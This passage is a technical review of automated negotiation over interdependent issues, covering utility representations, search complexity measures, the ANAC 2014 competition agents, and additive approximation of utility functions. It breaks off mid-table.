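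Klein and colleagues had used the pairwise case in 2003, in the form of an influence matrix. Their contracts consist of 100 possible clauses, and Sᵢ is 1 if clause *i* is in the contract. A party's utility is

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·Sᵢ·Sⱼ

The 100 × 100 matrix H has a cell for every pair of clauses. Each diagonal cell pairs a clause with itself, so it holds the value of that clause alone. Each pair of different clauses has two cells, whose values are added together. Klein and colleagues filled every cell with a random number between −1 and 1.

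They also measured how much interactions between clauses harm a simple procedure. A mediator proposes a contract, changes one clause at a time, and keeps a change only if both parties prefer the result. On average, this procedure reached 98% of the highest possible social welfare when the clauses were independent, and still reached 87% when every pair of clauses interacted.

### Boxes in the outcome space

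Terms for groups of yes/no issues become awkward when an issue has many values and a party cares about ranges of them. Most work on complex negotiation instead uses hypercube constraints. A constraint is a box-shaped region of the outcome space with a utility attached, and a bid's utility is the sum over all the boxes that contain it:

u(x) = Σ w(c), over every constraint c that contains x

Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, illustrate this with two issues and three constraints. The constraint worth 5 restricts only one issue, so it forms a band across the whole plane. The other two, worth 10 and 12, restrict both issues and form rectangles. The bid (2, 3) lies in the band and in the rectangle worth 10, so it scores 15. The bid (4, 2) lies only in the band and scores 5. A bid that satisfied only the most valuable constraint would score 12,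 less than a bid that satisfied the other two. A designer can divide these raw scores by the highest total to get utilities between 0 and 1.

Þórsson gives a more realistic case, in which a pension fund negotiates with a government over a bond's interest rate and the time until repayment. The fund has long-term liabilities, so it values any bond of 15 to 30 years at 1.0, whatever the rate. Medium rates combined with medium terms get 0.5, and short bonds with high rates are barely acceptable, at 0.4. A bond that falls in both of the last two boxes gets 0.9, nearly as much as the ideal, because the formula adds their values whether or not the fund likes the bond that much. A designer who thinks the overlap deserves only 0.5 has to add another box with a negative value.

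Boxes can reproduce any table of utilities if each bid gets its own box, but this takes as many boxes as there are bids. Aydoğan and colleagues also allow negated constraints, which apply to bids outside the box and can shorten the description. ANAC adopted boxes for its 2014 competition because the organisers didn't want to limit interactions to small groups of issues. A box that restricts ten issues takes 21 numbers, namely a lower and an upper limit for each issue and the utility.

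### Utility graphs and hypergraphs

Robu and colleagues draw a utility graph to show the connections between issues, which a list of terms or boxes doesn't show at a glance. The graph has a node for each issue and an edge between any two issues that appear in the same term. In the example with four items, edges join item 2 to each of the others, and items 1, 3 and 4 have no edges between them. The best choice for item 1 still depends on items 3 and 4, because they affect whether item 2 is worth having.

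The graph represents a factored utility function, which divides the issues into clusters that may overlap, gives each cluster a table of values, and adds up the entries that match the bid. A table doubles in size with each yes/no item in its cluster, so Robu and colleagues allow at most four items per cluster, or 16 entries. Items in different clusters can still influence each other indirectly through items that belong to several clusters. When few issues link one part of the graph to another, an algorithm can fix the values of those issues and search the parts separately, which is how *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* handles large graphs.

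An ordinary graph loses some information. Suppose three components are worthless unless a factory gets all of them. The graph has an edge between every two components, and so does the graph of a factory with three separate pair effects. A hypergraph avoids the confusion by letting one edge join any number of issues. In Hadfi and Ito (2014), in *Addressing Complexity in Multi-Issue Negotiation via Utility Hypergraphs*, the issues are the nodes and each constraint is an edge that joins all the issues it restricts. (When the connections run between separate deals, as they do for the factory managers in ANAC's supply chain league, the agent also has to allow for some of the deals falling through.)

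Hadfi (2015), in *Utility Hyper-graphs for Complex Decision Making*, writes out a function of seven issues this way:

u = φ₁(i₁, i₂, i₆) + φ₂(i₁, i₃, i₅, i₆, i₇) + φ₃(i₂, i₄, i₅) + φ₄(i₁, i₂, i₃, i₄, i₆, i₇) + φ₅(i₃, i₆)

If each issue has ten values, a table of all bids has ten million entries. Five tables, one for each φ, have about 1.1 million entries in total, nearly all of them in φ₄, which covers six issues. If each φ is a box, 43 numbers are enough to describe all five. The hypergraph shows which issues interact, but the reduction in size depends just as much on how simple each interaction is.

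Hadfi describes such functions as nonlinear in the issues but linear in the constraints, because the utility is a sum over constraints. The best bid can still be hard to find, since issue i₆ appears in four of the five terms and a value that satisfies one may fall outside the range that another requires.

### What makes a function hard to search

Imagine an agent that can look up the utility of any bid but can't see the boxes, and begins by trying bids at random. Þórsson shows that the chance of a random bid landing in a given box is

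(v / n)^γ

where γ is the number of issues that the box restricts (its dimension), *v* is the number of values it allows on each of them (its width), and *n* is the number of values that each issue has. The table gives this chance for issues with ten values.

| Values allowed per issue | 1 issue restricted | 2 issues | 4 issues | 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
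| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.16% | 0.00001% |

The total number of issues doesn't appear in the formula. If the only box restricts one of 50 issues to three values, a random bid satisfies it 30% of the time. If it restricts all 50 to three values each, the chance is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. A large outcome space can therefore contain boxes that are hard to satisfy, but its size alone doesn't make the search difficult.

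The best bid usually lies where several boxes overlap, and an overlap is at least as hard to find as any of the boxes that form it. If two bands on different issues each allow two of ten values, a random bid has a one in five chance of falling in each band but only a one in 25 chance of falling in both. The number of possible overlaps also grows exponentially with the number of boxes. Three boxes can create up to seven regions, counting the boxes themselves, and ten can create up to 1,023.

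Boxes also create flat regions. Inside a box, or outside all of them, small changes to a bid often leave its utility the same, so an agent can't tell which direction to search. Influence matrices are easier to search. Klein and colleagues note that the highest peaks of such functions also tend to be the widest. In their simulations, which had about 10³⁰ possible contracts, parties reached 40% to 60% of the final social welfare within the first 100 proposals. Results from one representation are therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have the same number of issues and interactions.

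Hadfi and Ito tried to capture the difficulty of a hypergraph in one number, using entropy, a measure from information theory of how evenly something is spread:

H = −Σ πⱼ·log πⱼ

Here πⱼ describes how many issues constraint *j* involves. Entropy applies to shares that add up to 1, so each constraint's number of issues is divided by the total across all constraints. Four constraints with three issues each have shares of a quarter and an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one constraint has nine issues and the other three have one each, the entropy is 0.84. By this measure, a function dominated by a few large constraints is simpler than one with an even spread. Hadfi compared ten ways of distributing issues over constraints and found that the computing time of a search algorithm rose and fell with the entropy. That algorithm works directly on the constraints, so its running time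 is weak evidence about an agent that can only look up single bids.

Entropy also does not distinguish additive functions from non-additive ones. Four constraints with one issue each have an entropy of 1.39, the same as four with three issues each, although the sum of the one-issue constraints is an additive function. Hadfi is aware that the number of issues per constraint matters most, though the entropy formula does not reflect this, and observes that 100 issues with 100 one-issue constraints make a simpler problem than ten issues with ten two-issue constraints. Þórsson objects that the formula also ignores the width of the constraints and shows little about what happens as their dimension grows.

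Þórsson's own measure starts from the chance of a random hit:

C = −log[ (1/m)·(v/n)^γ + A/K ]

The number of boxes is *m*. *A* is a weighted sum over the overlaps that could form, counting each by how likely it is to occur and how likely a random bid is to hit it, and *K* is an upper limit on the number of distinct regions. The smaller the chances, the higher the complexity C. To test it, Þórsson built an agent that samples its utility function, fits a quadratic surrogate to the samples and looks for the best bid on the surrogate. The experiments covered 750 combinations of the number of issues, the number of boxes, their width and their dimension, always with ten values per issue. Four typical settings show the range of results:

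| Issues | Boxes | Issues per box | Values allowed | Chance of hitting a given box | −log of the first term | Utility of the bid found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 36% | 4.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 30 | 50 | 3 | 4 | 6.4% | 6.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 40 | 75 | 4 | 4 | 2.6% | 8.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.0064% | 14.3 | about 0 |

The values in the sixth column leave out the overlaps and still fall within the ranges of C that Þórsson reports for these four levels of performance. In these settings, calculating the overlaps adds very little to the simple chance of hitting a box.

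A box's dimension (the number of issues it restricts) and its width had by far the largest effects. Averaged over the other settings, the agent found bids worth 0.91 when each box restricted one issue and 0.74 when it restricted two. Bids averaged about 0.2 with boxes two values wide and 0.77 with boxes six values wide. Going from one restricted issue to ten roughly halved the utility when the boxes were wide and eliminated nearly all of it when they were narrow. Adding boxes lowered utility slightly but steadily, and adding issues beyond 20 made little difference.

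A smooth quadratic surrogate will do badly on small boxes, so part of this pattern may come from the method. But Þórsson also cites work by Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, who used no surrogate and found that a mediated protocol that coped with wide constraints did drastically worse with narrow ones. That makes it more likely that narrow boxes are hard in themselves.

Neither measure depends on where the boxes are. Þórsson's assumes that they are scattered at random and all have the same width and dimension. In people's preferences, the boxes probably do form groups. Fujita's test scenario generator can produce functions with one hill, two hills or several, as well as random ones, because Fujita regards all of these as patterns found in real negotiations. With 50 boxes piled into one hill, a few lucky samples would lead an agent to the top. The same 50 boxes scattered over the outcome space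 could have the same entropy and C but be much harder to search.

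## How agents search for good bids in very large outcome spaces

An agent with additive utility can find its favourite bid by choosing the best value on each issue. If its utility function is made of boxes and it has only query access to that function, it can look up the utility of any single bid, but it has no formula for finding the best bid, or the bids worth 0.8 when its target is 0.8.

In a small outcome space, an agent can check every bid, as PonPokoAgent did in 2017. Ten issues with ten values each make 10 billion possible bids, and an agent would have to check more than 55 million per second to finish in three minutes. With 50 such issues, a machine that checked a billion bids per second would need more than 10³³ years. In spaces this large, an agent can only sample a tiny fraction of the bids, so it has to choose its samples well.

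### The rules of the 2014 competition

ANAC made searching very large outcome spaces its main challenge in 2014, and Aydoğan and colleagues published the full results in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations* (2016). Each agent's preferences were a set of hypercube constraints over issues with ten whole-number values. An agent could call a function that returned the utility of a single bid, but the rules forbade it to read the constraints themselves. The two sides had three minutes in total to search for bids and reach a deal.

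The twelve scenarios covered every combination of issue count (10, 30 or 50), discount factor (0.5 or no discount) and reservation value (0.75 or none). The reservation value matters a good deal for interpreting the results. In half the scenarios, an agent that reached no deal still received 0.75 (before any discount), so a bid worth less than that was useless to it.

Teams from 13 institutions in eight countries submitted 21 agents, two of which did not run correctly. A full tournament among the other 19, with five repetitions, would have taken 1,026 hours, so the organisers split them at random into three pools for a qualifying round, which still took five computers two weeks. The best three agents from each pool, judged on individual utility and social welfare, reached the final, along with a fourth from one pool. In the final, each pair of the ten agents negotiated in both roles in all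 twelve scenarios, with five repetitions of each session.

In the call for participation, Fujita promised eight places in the final and said that social welfare would be measured by the product of the two parties' utilities, but the agents in the final were ranked by the sum.

### How the finalists searched

Gangster, by Dave de Jonge of the research institute IIIA-CSIC in Barcelona, used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new bids from the best ones found so far:

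1. Pick 120 bids at random and look up the utility of each.
2. Keep the ten best.
3. Breed 110 new bids, each of which takes some of its values from one surviving bid and the rest from another.
4. Look up the new bids and return to step 2.

Breeding suits utility functions whose boxes each restrict only a few issues. Suppose one survivor lies in a box that restricts issues 1 and 2, and another lies in a box that restricts issues 3 and 4. If a new bid takes each value from either parent with equal probability, it has at least a one in 16 chance of inheriting the four values that put it in both boxes. A random bid has a one in 625 chance of landing in both if each box allows two of the ten values on each issue it restricts. Boxes that restrict many issues are harder to pass on. A parent in a box that restricts ten issues passes all ten values to only one child in 1,024, unless the other parent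 shares some of them.

The agent Gangster ran two searches, one over the whole outcome space and one local. It stored the ten best bids from each, and it could propose a bid from an earlier round if that bid was better than any from the current round.

AgentM, by Makoto Niimi of the Nagoya Institute of Technology, used simulated annealing, which follows a single bid instead of a population. At each step the agent makes a small change to the bid and looks up the result. It always moves to a better bid, and it sometimes moves to a worse one. The usual probability of accepting a worse bid is

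p = e^(−loss / T)

where *loss* is the drop in utility and *T* is a "temperature" that starts high and falls with every step. (The name comes from metalworking, in which slow cooling lets a metal settle into a better structure.)

The couple choosing a wedding venue shows why accepting a loss helps. Their utility is 0.8 for January in the hall and 1.0 for June in the garden, but only 0.3 for January in the garden. At a temperature of 1, an annealing search that starts from January in the hall accepts the loss of 0.5 from changing the place with a probability of 61%, and it is then one step from the best bid. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is under 1%. Annealing can also cross the flat regions between boxes. A step that doesn't change the utility has a loss of zero, so the search always accepts it and keeps moving until it reaches a box.

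Hill climbing works like simulated annealing, except that the agent moves only to better bids and stops when no small change improves its current bid. It is quick but ends at the nearest local optimum, however poor. Sato and Ito (2016), in *WhaleAgent*, combined the two methods. Their agent first used hill climbing to look for a bid above its current target, which began at 0.9. If that failed, it started an annealing search from a random bid.

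Group2Agent, from a team at Delft University of Technology, used greedy coordinate descent, with each issue as a coordinate. The agent holds the rest of the deal fixed, tries every value of an issue, and keeps the change that helps most. Checking every single-issue change takes 90 look-ups with ten issues and 450 with 50, so the number of look-ups per step grows only in proportion to the number of issues. But because the method changes one issue at a time, it would find no improvement on January in the hall. On practice scenarios, its designers measured an average social welfare of 1.79, 0.03 below the best possible, and the agent found the optimum in three of 25 runs. In the final it averaged 1.56, though against opponents with other aims.

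*BraveCat* (2016) describes an agent designed around a different bottleneck, memory. At five bytes per bid, a list of all the bids in a ten-issue scenario would need 50 gigabytes, and the organisers guaranteed only 16 gigabytes on the tournament machines. BraveCat used iterative deepening, which searches a tree of options to a fixed depth, then starts again with a greater depth, until time runs out. This search has to store only the branch it is on. It saves no time, because it revisits the upper levels of the tree in every round.

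DoNA, by Eden Shalom Erez and Inon Zuckerman, hardly searched. It drew random bids to estimate what it could expect and otherwise followed preset behaviour.

### The final

| Agent | How it looked for bids | Individual utility | Social welfare (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentM | Simulated annealing | 0.755 | 1.645 (1) |
| DoNA | Random sampling | 0.742 | 1.474 (8) |
| Gangster | Genetic algorithm | 0.741 | 1.627 (2) |
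| WhaleAgent | Hill climbing, then annealing | 0.711 | 1.603 (4) |
| Group2Agent | Greedy coordinate descent | 0.708 | 1.562 (6) |
| E2Agent | Simulated annealing | 0.704 | 1.609 (3) |
| kGAgent | Genetic algorithm for several objectives | 0.677 | 1.463 (10) |
| AgentYK | Similarity to the opponent's past bids | 0.666 | 1.570 (5) |
| BraveCat | Iterative deepening | 0.662 | 1.545 (7) |
| Sobut | No search method described | 0.628 | 1.470 (9) |

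AgentM won both categories, but the top scores were close. The variances that Aydoğan and colleagues report give standard deviations of about 0.006 for AgentM's score, 0.003 for DoNA's and 0.002 for Gangster's. AgentM's lead of 0.012 is probably real, but DoNA's lead of 0.0016 over Gangster is too small to distinguish from chance.

No search method consistently ranked above the others. On individual utility, agents that used annealing came first, fourth and sixth, the two that used genetic algorithms came third and seventh, and one that sampled at random came second.

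The organisers also plotted social welfare against two other measures. Its correlation was 0.87 with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal and −0.9994 with the average distance between the outcome and the Pareto frontier. We can't learn much about strategy from the second correlation, because social welfare and distance from the frontier are nearly the same measure. An outcome far below the frontier has a low sum of utilities more or less by construction.

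The correlation with deals is weaker, evidently because agents differed in the quality of their deals as well as the number. Reservation values may also have weakened it. When a negotiation failed in a scenario with a reservation value of 0.75, the two agents still received up to 1.5 combined, which is more than DoNA and its opponents averaged over the whole final.

### Why DoNA fell from second to last

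After the competition, the organisers retested five of the finalists on 108 newly generated scenarios. These varied in the number of issues (2, 10 or 50), the number of constraints (1, 10, 50 or 100) and how each party's constraints were spread over the issues. There were three kinds of spread, which gave nine combinations for the two parties. The deadline stayed at three minutes, and the experiment included 21,600 negotiations. Some constraints were now bell-shaped or sloping instead of flat boxes, so an agent searching inside one could follow the slope towards higher utility.

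| Agent | Individual utility | With 2 issues | With 10 issues | With 50 issues | Social welfare | Distance from Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangster | 0.543 | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.475 | 1.057 | 0.117 |
| AgentM | 0.511 | 0.557 | 0.512 | 0.463 | 1.056 | 0.112 |
| WhaleAgent | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.509 | 0.469 | 1.046 | 0.117 |
| E2Agent | 0.478 | 0.492 | 0.503 | 0.439 | 0.936 | 0.180 |
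| DoNA | 0.353 | 0.366 | 0.431 | 0.261 | 0.652 | 0.349 |

Gangster now led on individual utility, and DoNA came last on every measure. Aydoğan and colleagues point out that DoNA faced four strong opponents here instead of nine mixed ones, and that the scenarios were different. They also blame its strategy of looking for a satisfactory bid rather than the best one.

The difference in scenarios probably matters most. DoNA chooses its strategy from a scenario's discount factor and reservation value, using a three-by-three grid with a preset strategy for each region. The final varied those two settings. The follow-up varied the number of issues and the constraints, and neither discounts nor reservation values appear in its published set-up. If the follow-up used neither, DoNA applied the same strategy all 108 times, regardless of the utility function.

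The lack of a fallback payoff probably also hurt DoNA in the follow-up. In half of the final's scenarios, an agent that held out too long still received 0.75, slightly more than DoNA's average. With a reservation value of zero, it would have received nothing. DoNA's distance from the Pareto frontier in the follow-up was three times that of the leading agents, which is consistent with frequent breakdowns. Its worst results came in scenarios with a single constraint per party, where it averaged 0.188.

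Poor search can't be the only reason DoNA came last. It also came last, by 0.126, with two issues, where there are only 100 possible bids and any program can check them all in a moment.

### Size and the spread of constraints

The two-issue scenarios also cast doubt on whether Gangster's win is evidence for genetic algorithms. Gangster beat WhaleAgent by 0.080 with two issues and by 0.073 with ten, but by only 0.006 with 50, where WhaleAgent had the higher social welfare (0.968 against 0.926). From two issues to 50, WhaleAgent's individual utility fell by 0.023, the smallest drop of any agent, while Gangster's and AgentM's each fell by more than 0.09. If Gangster's advantage came from its genetic algorithm, its lead should have grown with the outcome space, because search should matter more in larger spaces. More likely, Gangster bargained harder, which helped most when every agent could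 find good bids.

The number of constraints made little difference to Gangster, whose averages stayed between 0.522 and 0.558 from one constraint to a hundred. The spread of constraints over issues mattered much more.

| Spread of constraints | Gangster | AgentM | WhaleAgent | E2Agent | DoNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few restrict most issues, the rest only a few | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.602 | 0.488 |
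| All restrict the same number of issues | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.264 |
| Each restricts a random number of issues | 0.436 | 0.403 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.330 |

Aydoğan and colleagues rank the spreads by entropy, which makes the middle row of the table the most complex, followed by the bottom row and then the top. They conclude that AgentM is good at complex domains because it scored best in the middle row, but its lead over Gangster there is only 0.005. The entropy ranking also doesn't predict the scores, since four of the five agents did worst in the bottom row.

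The number of issues per constraint explains more. When each constraint restricts a random number of issues, a typical one in a 50-issue scenario restricts about 25 of them, and a sampled bid will almost never satisfy it. In the top row, most constraints restrict only a few issues, so they are easy to satisfy. The scores also depend on how much the two parties' constraints conflict, which the organisers did not control, so the gaps between rows don't reflect search difficulty alone.

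### The agent with a borrowed strategy

E2Agent, by Yuichi Enoki of the Nagoya Institute of Technology, is the most instructive entry because its bargaining strategy was already four years old. It extends Agent K, which won the first ANAC in 2010, when utilities were additive. Agent K set a target from the opponent's past offers and the time left, then searched random bids for one that beat the target. If it found none, it lowered the target a little.

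That last rule is harmless when good bids are easy to find, but when they are rare, it makes the agent concede only because its search missed them. E2Agent therefore used simulated annealing to find bids. It came sixth on individual utility, 0.051 behind the winner, and third on social welfare.

So a strategy designed for additive utility can compete on interdependent issues once it has a way to find bids. The result doesn't show how much the annealing contributed, because nobody entered Agent K or any other additive agent unchanged as a baseline. Each finalist also had its own way of conceding, accepting and modelling the opponent, so no two differed only in how they searched. Baarslag and colleagues had argued for swapping one component of an agent at a time, but neither the 2014 final nor the follow-up did so.

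A year later, Mori and Ito supplied part of the missing control in *Searching for Pareto Efficient Agreement Candidates based on Frequency Model*. They used simulated annealing and random sampling to search for the best bid, which had a utility of 1.0, in utility functions from ANAC 2014. They made 10,000 attempts with each method, looking up to 9,205 bids per attempt. The table gives the average utility of the best bid found.

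| Issues | Utility function | Annealing | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | first | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| 10 | second | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 30 | first | 0.989 | 0.763 |
| 30 | second | 1.000 | 0.769 |
| 40 | first | 0.999 | 0.759 |
| 40 | second | 0.981 | 0.733 |

With ten issues, random sampling was nearly as good on one function and scored 0.087 lower on the other. An unmodified Agent K might well have coped with the four ten-issue scenarios in the competition. With 30 issues or more, random sampling averaged at most 0.77. In the scenarios with a reservation value of 0.75, an agent using it would have found almost no bids better than no deal. It could have drawn more than 9,205 bids in three minutes, but each further draw has a smaller chance of improving on the best so far.

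Random sampling did almost as well with 40 issues as with 30, although the outcome space was ten billion times larger. This fits Þórsson's finding that adding issues beyond 20 made little difference to how hard a function is to search.

The cooling schedule explains the unusual number of look-ups. The search started at a temperature of 1 and ended at 0.0001. Mori and Ito give the cooling factor as 0.995, which would take only about 1,840 steps, but a factor of 0.999 takes almost exactly 9,205. They leave a comparison of annealing with genetic algorithms to future work.

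### Choosing where to search

An agent needs bids that meet its own utility target and that the opponent might accept. The opponent's offers are its only evidence of what the opponent will accept.

Mori and Ito's agent takes a bid the opponent has offered, changes one issue at a time to each of its possible values, and keeps every variant that is above its own target. With 50 issues this takes about 500 look-ups. Because there may be no good bid that close to the opponent's offer, the agent also runs simulated annealing. It then replaces values in the bid it has found with ones the opponent often proposes, as long as the bid stays above the target. In a test in which two agents each proposed their own best bids, adding the local search and the replacement step raised the opponent's average utility by 0.089 to 0.208 compared with annealing alone. Their effects were not measured separately.

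Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, proposed an agent that does most of its searching before the negotiation starts. It was designed for settings such as a trade fair where visitors' phones negotiate with nearby stalls over Bluetooth, so both computing time and messages are limited. The agent first explores its own utility function with a "niching" genetic algorithm, which keeps good bids that are far apart, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm tends to end up with near-copies of the same good bid. Bids that are far apart may lead to different regions in which a deal is possible.

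Once the talks begin, the agent breeds new bids by combining values from its own bids and the opponent's offers. These new bids are natural candidates for a deal, and the agent learns something about the opponent's preferences without building an explicit model of them. Each side may also send several offers per turn, which gives the other more to combine with its own bids.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison than the competition did. They tested their agent against a strategy that considers bids at its current target utility and picks those most similar to the opponent's last offers. Their agent did better when both could look up the same number of bids before the negotiation. It also did about as well as a version that knew the utility of every possible bid. Most of the benefit therefore came from sampling in response to the opponent's offers, and knowing the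 whole utility function would have added little. ANAC 2014 agents could make less use of this approach because they had no time to prepare.

### Later tests

*MoCaNA, un agent de négociation automatique utilisant la recherche arborescente de Monte-Carlo* (Buron, Guessoum and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had made programs strong at the board game Go. The program simulates many possible continuations from its current position, records how each ends, and runs more simulations of the moves that have gone well. In negotiation, a move is an offer, and the program needs a model of the opponent to simulate the replies. The agent plans several offers ahead, while the 2014 finalists mostly looked for one good bid at a time.

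MoCaNA beat most of the 2014 finalists, but under different conditions from those of the competition. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a test on the ten-issue version of the ANAC 2014 domain, with no discount, a reservation value of zero, and a deadline so distant that no negotiation reached it. Many of the 2014 agents lower their targets as time runs out, so they would hardly have moved from their opening demands in this test. Beating them is therefore weak evidence of better search, especially since random sampling had come close to annealing on ten issues.

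In the most recent test, *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, Robu and Klein still look up the utility of single bids, but they assume that the search also has information about which issues interact. A standard graph-partitioning program looks for a small set of linking issues whose removal splits the utility graph into separate clusters. For every combination of values for the linking issues, the search finds the best settlement of each cluster separately and adds up the results. It then keeps the combination with the highest total. Unlike annealing or breeding, this method is guaranteed to find the best outcome.

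A hundred yes/no issues make about 10³⁰ possible deals, but if six linking issues separate them into five clusters of 20, the search needs only about 336 million look-ups. The number of linking issues depends on the shape of the graph. Robu and Klein generated graphs with 50 yes/no issues and 50 pairwise interactions, for which an exhaustive search would take about 10¹⁵ look-ups.

| Type of graph | Linking issues | Average look-ups to find the optimum |
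|---|---|---|
| A few issues have most of the interactions | 2 to 4 | 60,669 |
| Mostly between neighbouring issues | 4 to 5 | 142,336 |
| Placed at random | 8 to 10 | 806,912 |

Robu and Klein expect real preferences to resemble the first type, because such graphs are common in online commerce and other networks. Their experiments don't test this assumption, because they used generated graphs, with an average of only one interaction per issue. Denser graphs were considerably harder, and a graph in which nearly every issue interacts with every other can't be split at all.

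They also suggest that the method could handle thousands of issues, which is harder to accept. They ran complete searches on up to 200 issues and estimated the computation needed beyond that. On graphs with up to 10,000 issues, the linking issues were still only 2.5% of the total, and they take this as a sign that such graphs remain manageable. But the computation doubles with each linking issue, so it depends on their number rather than their share. For 10,000 issues, 2.5% is 250, and 250 yes/no issues have about 10⁷⁵ combinations. The search would have to handle the links in stages, for example by splitting the clusters again, to approach 10,000 issues.

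The method would need even more computation if each issue had ten values. Six such issues have about a million combinations, as do twenty yes/no issues, so the clusters would have to be much smaller.

An agent in the 2014 competition could not have used this method directly, because it had no access to the graph. If the issues were yes/no and interacted only in pairs, it could have worked out the graph by looking up the utility of the empty deal, each item alone and each pair of items. These utilities determine every term in the function, and 50 issues require 1,276 look-ups. This does not work for boxes that restrict many issues, because a box on ten issues adds nothing to a bid's utility unless all ten values fall inside it.

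## Simplifying one's own utility function

The agents in the 2014 competition searched their original utility functions, including the flat regions. An agent can instead search a simpler function that replaces its own. *Eliminating issue dependencies in complex negotiation domains* lists this as one of three ways to cope with interdependent issues, along with using a mediator and having exponentially more computing power.

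The simpler function can be wrong about some bids, because an agent can look up a bid's true utility before proposing it, and each look-up takes almost no computation. The function only has to lead the agent to bids with high true utility.

### Averaging the interactions away

Take a function that Þórsson uses as an example, in which each of two issues can have any value from 0 to 10:

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy + 6x − y

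The interaction term 2xy makes each issue worth more when the other is high. A designer who wants an additive function could delete the term or replace it with its average effect. Since x and y each average 5, 2xy is worth 10x on average to someone choosing x and 10y to someone choosing y. Replacing 2xy with 10x + 10y gives −x² + 16x + 9y.

| Function the agent searches | Best bid it finds | True value of that bid | Same value on a scale from 0 to 1 |
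|---|---|---|---|
| f itself | (10, 10) | 150 | 1.00 |
| Interaction deleted | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.26 |
| Interaction averaged | (8, 10) | 134 | 0.92 |

The averaged function leads to a good bid but gives an unreliable estimate of its utility. Adding both 10x and 10y counts some of the interaction twice, which makes the estimates 50 too high on average. Once the designer subtracts 50, the remaining error is 2(x − 5)(y − 5). This is zero when either issue is at its midpoint and reaches its largest magnitude, 50, in the corners. The best bid is in a corner, so the corrected function gives it a utility of 100 instead of 150.

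Plain averaging did worse for the couple choosing a wedding venue, because it ranked their second-best bid last. Tykhonov (2010), in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies*, presents a more selective method called WAID, developed with Koen Hindriks and Catholijn Jonker. It relies on the observation that the talks are unlikely to end in a deal that is very bad or nearly perfect for the agent, since one of the two sides would refuse it. The approximation therefore needs to be accurate mainly in between. The method has four steps:

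1. Estimate the utility *m* of the deal that the agent can expect. If the parties' interests were exactly opposed, a fair deal would give each of them 0.5. Usually there is something to gain from trading, so *m* lies between 0.5 and 1. Þórsson gives 0.75 as the reference point.
2. Choose a weighting function that gives a bid of utility *m* a weight of 1 and other bids less.
3. For each value of an issue, calculate the weighted average of the evaluation function over all settings of the other issues. These averages become the scores in an additive function.
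4. Compare the additive function with the true one, to see how large the errors are at the utility levels that matter.

An agent that knows nothing about its opponent can set *m* halfway between the lowest utility it would accept and the highest it could get. With 0.5 and 1, that is again 0.75. If the agent is fairly sure of *m*, Tykhonov recommends a bell-shaped weight:

ψ = e^(−(u − m)² / σ²)

Here *u* is the true utility of the bid, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If the agent is unsure, Tykhonov recommends the flatter curve ψ = 2u/m − u²/m², which takes more bids into account.

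For the couple's four bids, let *m* be 0.75 and σ be 0.19, the spread in one of Tykhonov's examples. June in the garden has a utility of 1.0 and a weight of 0.18. June in the hall has a utility of 0.2 and a weight of 0.0002, so the weighted average for June is almost 1.0. The same calculation gives 0.80 for January, 0.99 for the garden and 0.80 for the hall. If month and place count equally, the approximate utility of a bid is the mean of its two weighted averages.

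| Bid | True utility | Best additive fit, unweighted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, garden | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.99 |
| January, hall | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| January, garden | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.89 |
| June, hall | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.90 |

The weighted function is within 0.01 of the true utility for the two good bids and far too high for the two bad ones. An agent that used it to find a bid worth 0.9 would propose June in the hall, which the couple value at 0.2.

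Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov therefore had the agent check the true utility of each candidate bid it finds using the approximation. If the approximate and true utilities differ by more than a threshold δ, the agent discards the bid and tries the one whose approximate utility is next closest to its target. With δ = 0.02, the agent would discard both of the couple's bad bids and keep both good ones. It also uses the true function to judge the opponent's offers, so it can't accept a bad one by mistake.

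The check can also discard good bids, because it rejects bids that are underrated as well as those that are overrated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain average rates the best bid of f at 0.74 when it is worth 1, so an agent with δ = 0.02 would never propose it. A rule that discarded only overrated bids would avoid this.

### How much averaging costs

Tykhonov's main example is a job candidate who negotiates over working days and employer-provided childcare. Three days of childcare raise the utility of a five-day week from 0.13 to 0.96. For someone who isn't working, the same childcare lowers it from 0.5 to 0.13. This is hard to approximate with an additive function, and the error was almost 0.5 for some bids. The worst errors were for bids with more childcare than work, which neither side would seriously propose.

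The candidate's agent bargained once with the true function, checking every bid, and once with the approximation. Both negotiations lasted four rounds and ended with 4.5 working days and two days of childcare. By Tykhonov's formulas, that deal is worth 0.75 to the candidate, and the approximation was designed to be most accurate near the expected utility of 0.74. This one example therefore gives little evidence about negotiations that end at other utilities.

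Tykhonov also ran more than 40,000 negotiations on randomly generated functions with three to six issues. An agent that used the approximation negotiated against one that searched its own function exhaustively. Tykhonov compared the results with those of negotiations in which both agents searched exhaustively. With four issues and no check, averaging lowered the agent's utility by a mean of only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.09. But the agent had a 19.6% chance of ending up more than 10% worse off. A check with δ = 0.01 brought the mean loss close to zero and halved the standard deviation to 0.045.

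A stricter check makes the agent go through more candidates. The table gives the results for five issues.

| Threshold δ | Standard deviation of the difference in outcome | Candidates checked, in the great majority of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.033 to 0.044 | up to about 400 |
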